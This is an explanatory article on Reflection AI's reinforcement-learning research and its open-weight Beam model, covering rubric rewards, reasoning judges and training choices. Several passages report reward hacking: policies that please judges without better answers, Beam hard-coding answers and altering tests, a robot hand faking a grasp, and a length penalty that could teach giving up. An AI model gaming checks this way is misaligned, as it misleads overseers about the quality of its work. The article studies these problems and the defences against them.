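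Aggarwal and colleagues found that the drawbacks of narrow training depend on the task. They trained copies of the same model on problems about the same topics but with different kinds of answer. The copy that had to derive mathematical expressions also improved on numerical and multiple-choice tests. The copy that trained only on multiple-choice questions did worse overall, and worse even on multiple-choice tests, scoring 35% on one of them to the first copy's 46%. The team suspects that it learned to work backwards from the options. So training on a narrow task doesn't guarantee skill even at that task if the model can earn the reward through a shortcut.

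### Rubrics and judges that reason

Since 2025, researchers have tried to extend RL to tasks without an automatic check by making the reward more specific. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with a good reference answer to work from. A second language model, the judge, then scored the policy's answers. In one version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

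r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about common mistakes 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer misses only the important one, it earns 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76.

The best results came from a looser version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain is less certain because the model that judged answers in training also graded the test.

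Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, a model trained with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% with a reference answer alone, 32.0% with a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric based on one. Rubrics therefore work best for tasks where a good answer is already known.

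Another approach is to have the judge reason before it gives a score. Aggarwal and colleagues collected attempts at difficult maths problems from a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. A large language model labelled each attempt as correct or incorrect, and the team used RL to train a judge with 32 billion parameters to reason its way to the same verdicts. They then used this judge to train the policy on 3,000 problems, without showing the judge the correct answers. The policy's average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. The best conventional reward model, which gives a score without reasoning, raised it only to 36.1%.

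The judge was much larger than the conventional reward models, which explains at most part of the gap. When the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own attempts, the average still rose to 38.8%. Training this small judge brought no further improvement. Training the large judge on other models' attempts didn't help either, even though it got better at judging those models. It had to learn from the answers of the policy it would score. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation for the fall in true reward, that reward models fail on answers unlike those they learned from. The judge may therefore need retraining as the policy changes.

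Policies still learn to exploit these rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested rubric training much as Gao and colleagues had tested reward models, using one judge for training and a stronger one to measure true quality. The policy learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the problem, because the policy then had no fixed target to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true reward plus noise and a bias towards, for example, long or flattering answers. In this model, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias. Better rubrics and stronger judges reduce the bias, which lets developers train for longer, but they don't make the score a ground truth.

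### Whether safety is reliability

Laskin told Sequoia Capital that, to him, "safety is reliability". An agent that breaks things on a user's computer is unsafe, and people want a system that does what they intended and asked. There is a good case for this view, since an agent with access to a user's files can permanently delete data through a single error in a long task. Making agents more reliable prevents such accidents, and developers have a commercial reason to do it.

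The objection is that an agent can reliably pursue the wrong goal. A chatbot that refuses every request is consistent, and so is a model that works "Tuesday" into every story. More training against the same reward would entrench the behaviour. Human oversight during training does not always prevent this. A robotic hand mentioned by Gao and colleagues, trained on human feedback, became more reliable at winning approval by learning to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so.

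Laskin could reply that his definition already includes what people intended, so none of these systems counts as reliable. But then a high benchmark score cannot show that an agent is reliable. The score only measures how often the agent passes a check, and Laskin's argument about rewards is that an agent can pass a check without doing what people wanted. His definition also covers only the intentions of the person giving the instructions, so an agent that reliably helps a criminal break into other people's computers would meet it while being unsafe for everyone else.

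## How these views shaped Reflection AI's research

Reflection AI changed its plans twice in its first two years, but it kept Laskin's belief that RL would give language models depth. On its research page, it still says it is convinced that RL at scale will open up the next frontier of capability.

### From a general recipe to autonomous coding

In 2024 Laskin and Antonoglou were looking for a general recipe for training agents, and they tried out approaches on agents that browsed the web, wrote code and operated a computer. This followed from Laskin's view that pre-training had already given models broad abilities. If so, the same kind of RL should make an agent more skilled in any domain that had tasks, an environment and a way to check the results.

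The company launched publicly in March 2025 with a narrower plan. According to a critical profile by Turing Post (2026), Reflection intended first to build a superintelligent coding system and then to use it as a blueprint for other work done on a computer. Laskin said they started with code because it suits language models and because a computer can check the results. The second reason applies his argument about rewards to the choice of product. In a conference talk, *RL for Autonomous Coding*, his colleague Aakanksha Chowdhery (2025) similarly argued that running a program gives immediate feedback, and that the hard part is turning occasional correct answers into reliable behaviour across a whole engineering workflow.

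Reflection's first product, Asimov, came out in July 2025. It answers engineers' questions about large codebases, because Reflection thought engineers spend more effort understanding existing systems than writing new code. Asimov indexes the code together with design documents, chat messages and records of past bugs. According to the conference's notes on Chowdhery's talk, at launch several retrieval agents, each able to read a lot of text at once, searched this material, and a reasoning agent with a much shorter context combined what they found. The underlying models came from other companies, so Asimov was a weak test of Reflection's own training methods.

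Laskin also argued for training on real engineering work instead of contest problems. A contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, but the reason for a strange piece of a company's code may exist only in an old chat message. An agent that excels at contests can therefore still fail to understand a real codebase.

### Why Reflection trained its own base model

In October 2025 Reflection raised $2 billion and announced that it would build open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Antonoglou told Turing Post that RL at the frontier needs "an extremely powerful base model" and that the West had no open one, since Meta's Llama 4 was not particularly strong. TBPN Digest's *reflection ai raises 2b to build the american deepseek* (2025) describes the project as an American DeepSeek. The project also had a commercial and geopolitical rationale, because legal and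 compliance worries kept many companies from using Chinese models.

The technical half of Antonoglou's argument has good support. RL needs some successes to reinforce, and a stronger base model produces more of them. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection later gave a formula for how fast RL amplifies a behaviour:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · π(1 − π)

π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, log(π / (1 − π)). The advantage g is how much better those attempts score than the others, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If the behaviour appears in half of all attempts, π(1 − π) is 0.25. If it appears in 1% of them, π(1 − π) is about 0.01, so the log-odds grow 25 times more slowly.

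Reflection fitted the constant on a single run. A related formula for the reward itself predicted the gains across 318 post-training runs with a correlation of 0.79. These runs concerned conduct, such as following instructions and avoiding needless formatting, so they support Antonoglou's point about frontier agents only indirectly. Khatri and colleagues provide more direct support. They compared model sizes and found that the larger model did better with much less RL.

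Reflection needed a strong base model, but it did not have to train one itself. It could have applied RL to one of the strong open-weight models that Chinese developers had already released. Its decision to start from scratch therefore also depended on commercial and geopolitical reasons. That decision brought the company closer to the objection Hsu raised in March 2025, that more RL might not help much without a better base model. Laskin had started from the idea that others had solved breadth, but Reflection now had to reproduce their solution before it could work on depth.

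### How Reflection trained Beam

Reflection announced its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and use only eight at a time to reduce computation.

Pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips and covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The main RL run then took four weeks on 10,500 of the same chips, so Reflection spent at least 1.7 times as much chip time on RL as on pre-training. This decision reflects Laskin's thesis more plainly than any the company had made before, since RL had been a fairly small last step in the language model pipeline he described in 2024.

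The run began with a model that had been briefly trained by imitation to learn the format of answers and tool calls. Reflection then used a method similar to DeepSeek's GRPO, with no tree search. Beam's training, like AlphaGo's, moved from imitation to RL on outcomes, but the search takes place inside the model's own reasoning and tool use.

Beam's attempts at tasks, called rollouts, were much longer than a single answer to a maths question. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in 50 took more than an hour. About one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest would have left most of the chips idle, so Reflection kept updating the model while rollouts were in progress, and several versions of Beam could contribute to the same one. The run produced more than 100 million rollouts. According to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's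 Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Reflection started about 1.3 billion sandboxes (the isolated computing environments in which the model works), including those for evaluations and experiments.

Reflection found "no sign of a plateau" in its evaluations as the RL computation grew. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Beam solved 35% of tasks on the first attempt when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end. However, the company changed the mix of training tasks five times during the run and added a harder set of software tasks at the 83% mark, so the last gain may owe as much to the new tasks as to the extra computation. The model also had fewer old tasks left to learn from, since the share of contest programming problems it could reliably solve rose from about 10% at the start to about 70% by the end.

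The changes in the training mix give some evidence on whether RL in one environment helps in another. For about a quarter of the run, Beam trained only on mathematics, science and contest programming. Its software engineering scores stayed about the same during that time, which fits Laskin's view that contest problems are no substitute for engineering work. But its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run included any search tasks.

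*Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's claim at launch that Beam had become better at browsing with no browsing tasks in the training mix. The technical report limits this claim to the first 83% of the run. The imitation phase had also drawn on every training domain, so Beam had probably seen examples of searching before RL began. Even so, the result counts against a strong version of Laskin's worry that RL ties an agent to the tools it trains with.

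### Keeping the rewards honest

Most of Beam's rewards were all or nothing. For software tasks, hidden tests checked whether the model's changes worked. For maths problems, a program compared the model's answers with known solutions, and a judge model did the same for science questions. For reports, spreadsheets and other professional documents, a judge scored the work against a weighted rubric, and the model earned 1 if the total passed a threshold and 0 otherwise.

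Reflection began with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. It wanted tasks with "zero noise in their rewards", which is close to Laskin's idea of ground truth. To approximate this, it required each software test to fail before the known fix and pass after it. One judge then looked for tests that rejected reasonable solutions, and another tried to write wrong solutions that would pass. For command-line tasks, Reflection built an agent solely to try to earn the reward without doing the work, and discarded every task on which it succeeded.

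This did not stop reward hacking. During the run, another judge examined the software and command-line solutions that had passed their tests, looking for hard-coded answers, altered tests and similar tricks. If it found one, the attempt counted as a failure. Although Laskin had chosen this domain because its results could be checked, Reflection had to keep updating this judge's instructions as Beam discovered new tricks. The company also monitored Beam's reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but did not directly penalise the reasoning, presumably because a penalty could teach the model to hide such intentions.

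Training the model for conversation was harder still. Reflection trained a separate copy for safety, accuracy and helpfulness, partly with a reward model that compared its answers with those of other models. In the first version of this training, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the second version, quality levelled off early. It rose throughout the final version, after the team switched to stronger judges, compared the model's answers with better ones and fixed known reward hacks. The team also collected new human ratings of the latest model's answers every two weeks, because only fresh ratings could reliably show when those answers had stopped matching people's preferences.

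To combine the two specialised copies, Reflection trained a third model, the released Beam. This student model attempted tasks itself, with one of the two copies acting as its teacher for each attempt. At every token, training reduced the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities. The student had a target at every step, as AlphaGo Zero had from its search, and needed no reward. AlphaGo Zero's targets came from a search that was stronger than the network, whereas Beam's came from models that RL had already trained. The method transfers the depth those models gained from RL to a single model that keeps both sets of skills.

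### The token penalty

Users pay for every token, so Reflection wanted Beam to finish tasks in as few as possible. It subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to each attempt's length. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because writing less is easier than doing the work.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for a correct solution and loses 0.01 for every thousand tokens it uses. A serious attempt takes 30,000 tokens, for a penalty of 0.30, while giving up after 1,000 tokens loses only 0.01. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 29%. An agent with a 13% success rate, which Laskin considered a good starting point for RL, would score higher on average by giving up.

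A smaller penalty does not necessarily solve the problem. Under DeepSeek's version of GRPO, if eight attempts all fail, seven after 30,000 tokens and one after 1,000, the short one gets an advantage of +2.65. A single correct solution among eight would get the same advantage if there were no penalty. Cutting the penalty to a tenth would not change the short attempt's advantage, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which would also shrink to a tenth.

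Antonoglou's answer is to use a very large amount of RL, which he says teaches a model to solve the task and stay brief at the same time. In the example, this works once serious attempts succeed more than 29% of the time. But if the model has already learned to give up every time, more RL won't help, because there are no successes to reinforce. The starting success rate therefore matters as well as the amount of training, which is another reason to start with a strong base model. Reflection also removed tasks that the model almost never solved, where it would have been most likely to learn to give up.

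Beam seems to have avoided this problem. The median length of its answers stayed fairly stable between changes in the task mix while its scores rose, and it did better than the model from the imitation phase at similar lengths. Asked what Beam gave up for shorter answers, Antonoglou replied, "You don't give up anything." That is true compared with the earlier model. But Reflection also trained Beam to follow a requested level of effort, which limits how many tokens it may use. Its DeepSWE score keeps rising with that limit, so a user who chooses low effort does give up some accuracy.

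### How Beam compares with other open models

Beam is competitive with other open models but does not lead them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents at a command line, Beam scored 80.1 by Reflection's own figures, against 88.3 for Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 80.9, ahead of the 77.6 of Inkling, an American open model from Thinking Machines Lab. According to *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, Beam trailed the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max on every score reported in Reflection's launch table, and Kimi K3 on all but one. It also trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model of similar size, on seven of nine scores.

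Reflection's main claim is that Beam is efficient, matching the older GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the computation. Constantin notes that Reflection called this comparison approximate rather than measured. In a separate test of conversation against GLM-5.2, human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. Reflection's chart of scores against tokens used leaves out DeepSeek, so it doesn't show whether Beam compares well with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on efficiency, as Antonoglou claims.

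On the day Reflection announced Beam, the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis wrote that early indicators suggested it would be among the most token-efficient open models the firm had seen for its level of intelligence, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026). But Beam scores 30 on the firm's overall index, which places it tenth among open-weight models, as the forecasting company FutureSearch points out in a sceptical assessment of Reflection's prospects. The day before Beam's weights came out, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a larger open model that uses 42 billion parameters per token to Beam's 23 billion. Meta calls it the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

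### Slow delivery and the cost of changing course

The main criticism of Reflection before Beam was that it had little to show. In March 2026, two years after its founding, it had released no models or datasets, and visitors to Asimov's website could not join the waiting list. Turing Post accepted the reasoning behind the turn to base models, since RL produces only limited gains on a weak one, but thought that Reflection had chosen "the slowest possible road in the fastest market". A coding company could have earned money and learned from customers while it improved its models. Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic launched in February 2025, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early 2026.

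The delay also made it harder to follow Laskin's own recipe. In 2024 he had expected products to supply most of the tasks for RL, but without a widely used product, Reflection had to take Beam's tasks from public collections, buy them from vendors or generate them. This took a lot of work, including filtering. In one set of generated office tasks, an independent group of judges rejected more than half of those that had passed the first round of checks.

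Beam's release showed that Reflection could deliver a model, as Turing Post acknowledged in an update. It is still unclear whether the company can overtake its rivals or build a lasting business, but outside developers can at least examine and adapt Beam. Reflection published recipes for further training and tools for measuring how changes affect Beam's abilities and safeguards, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. It withheld the complete pre-training data and the full training pipeline, so others cannot repeat the whole process.
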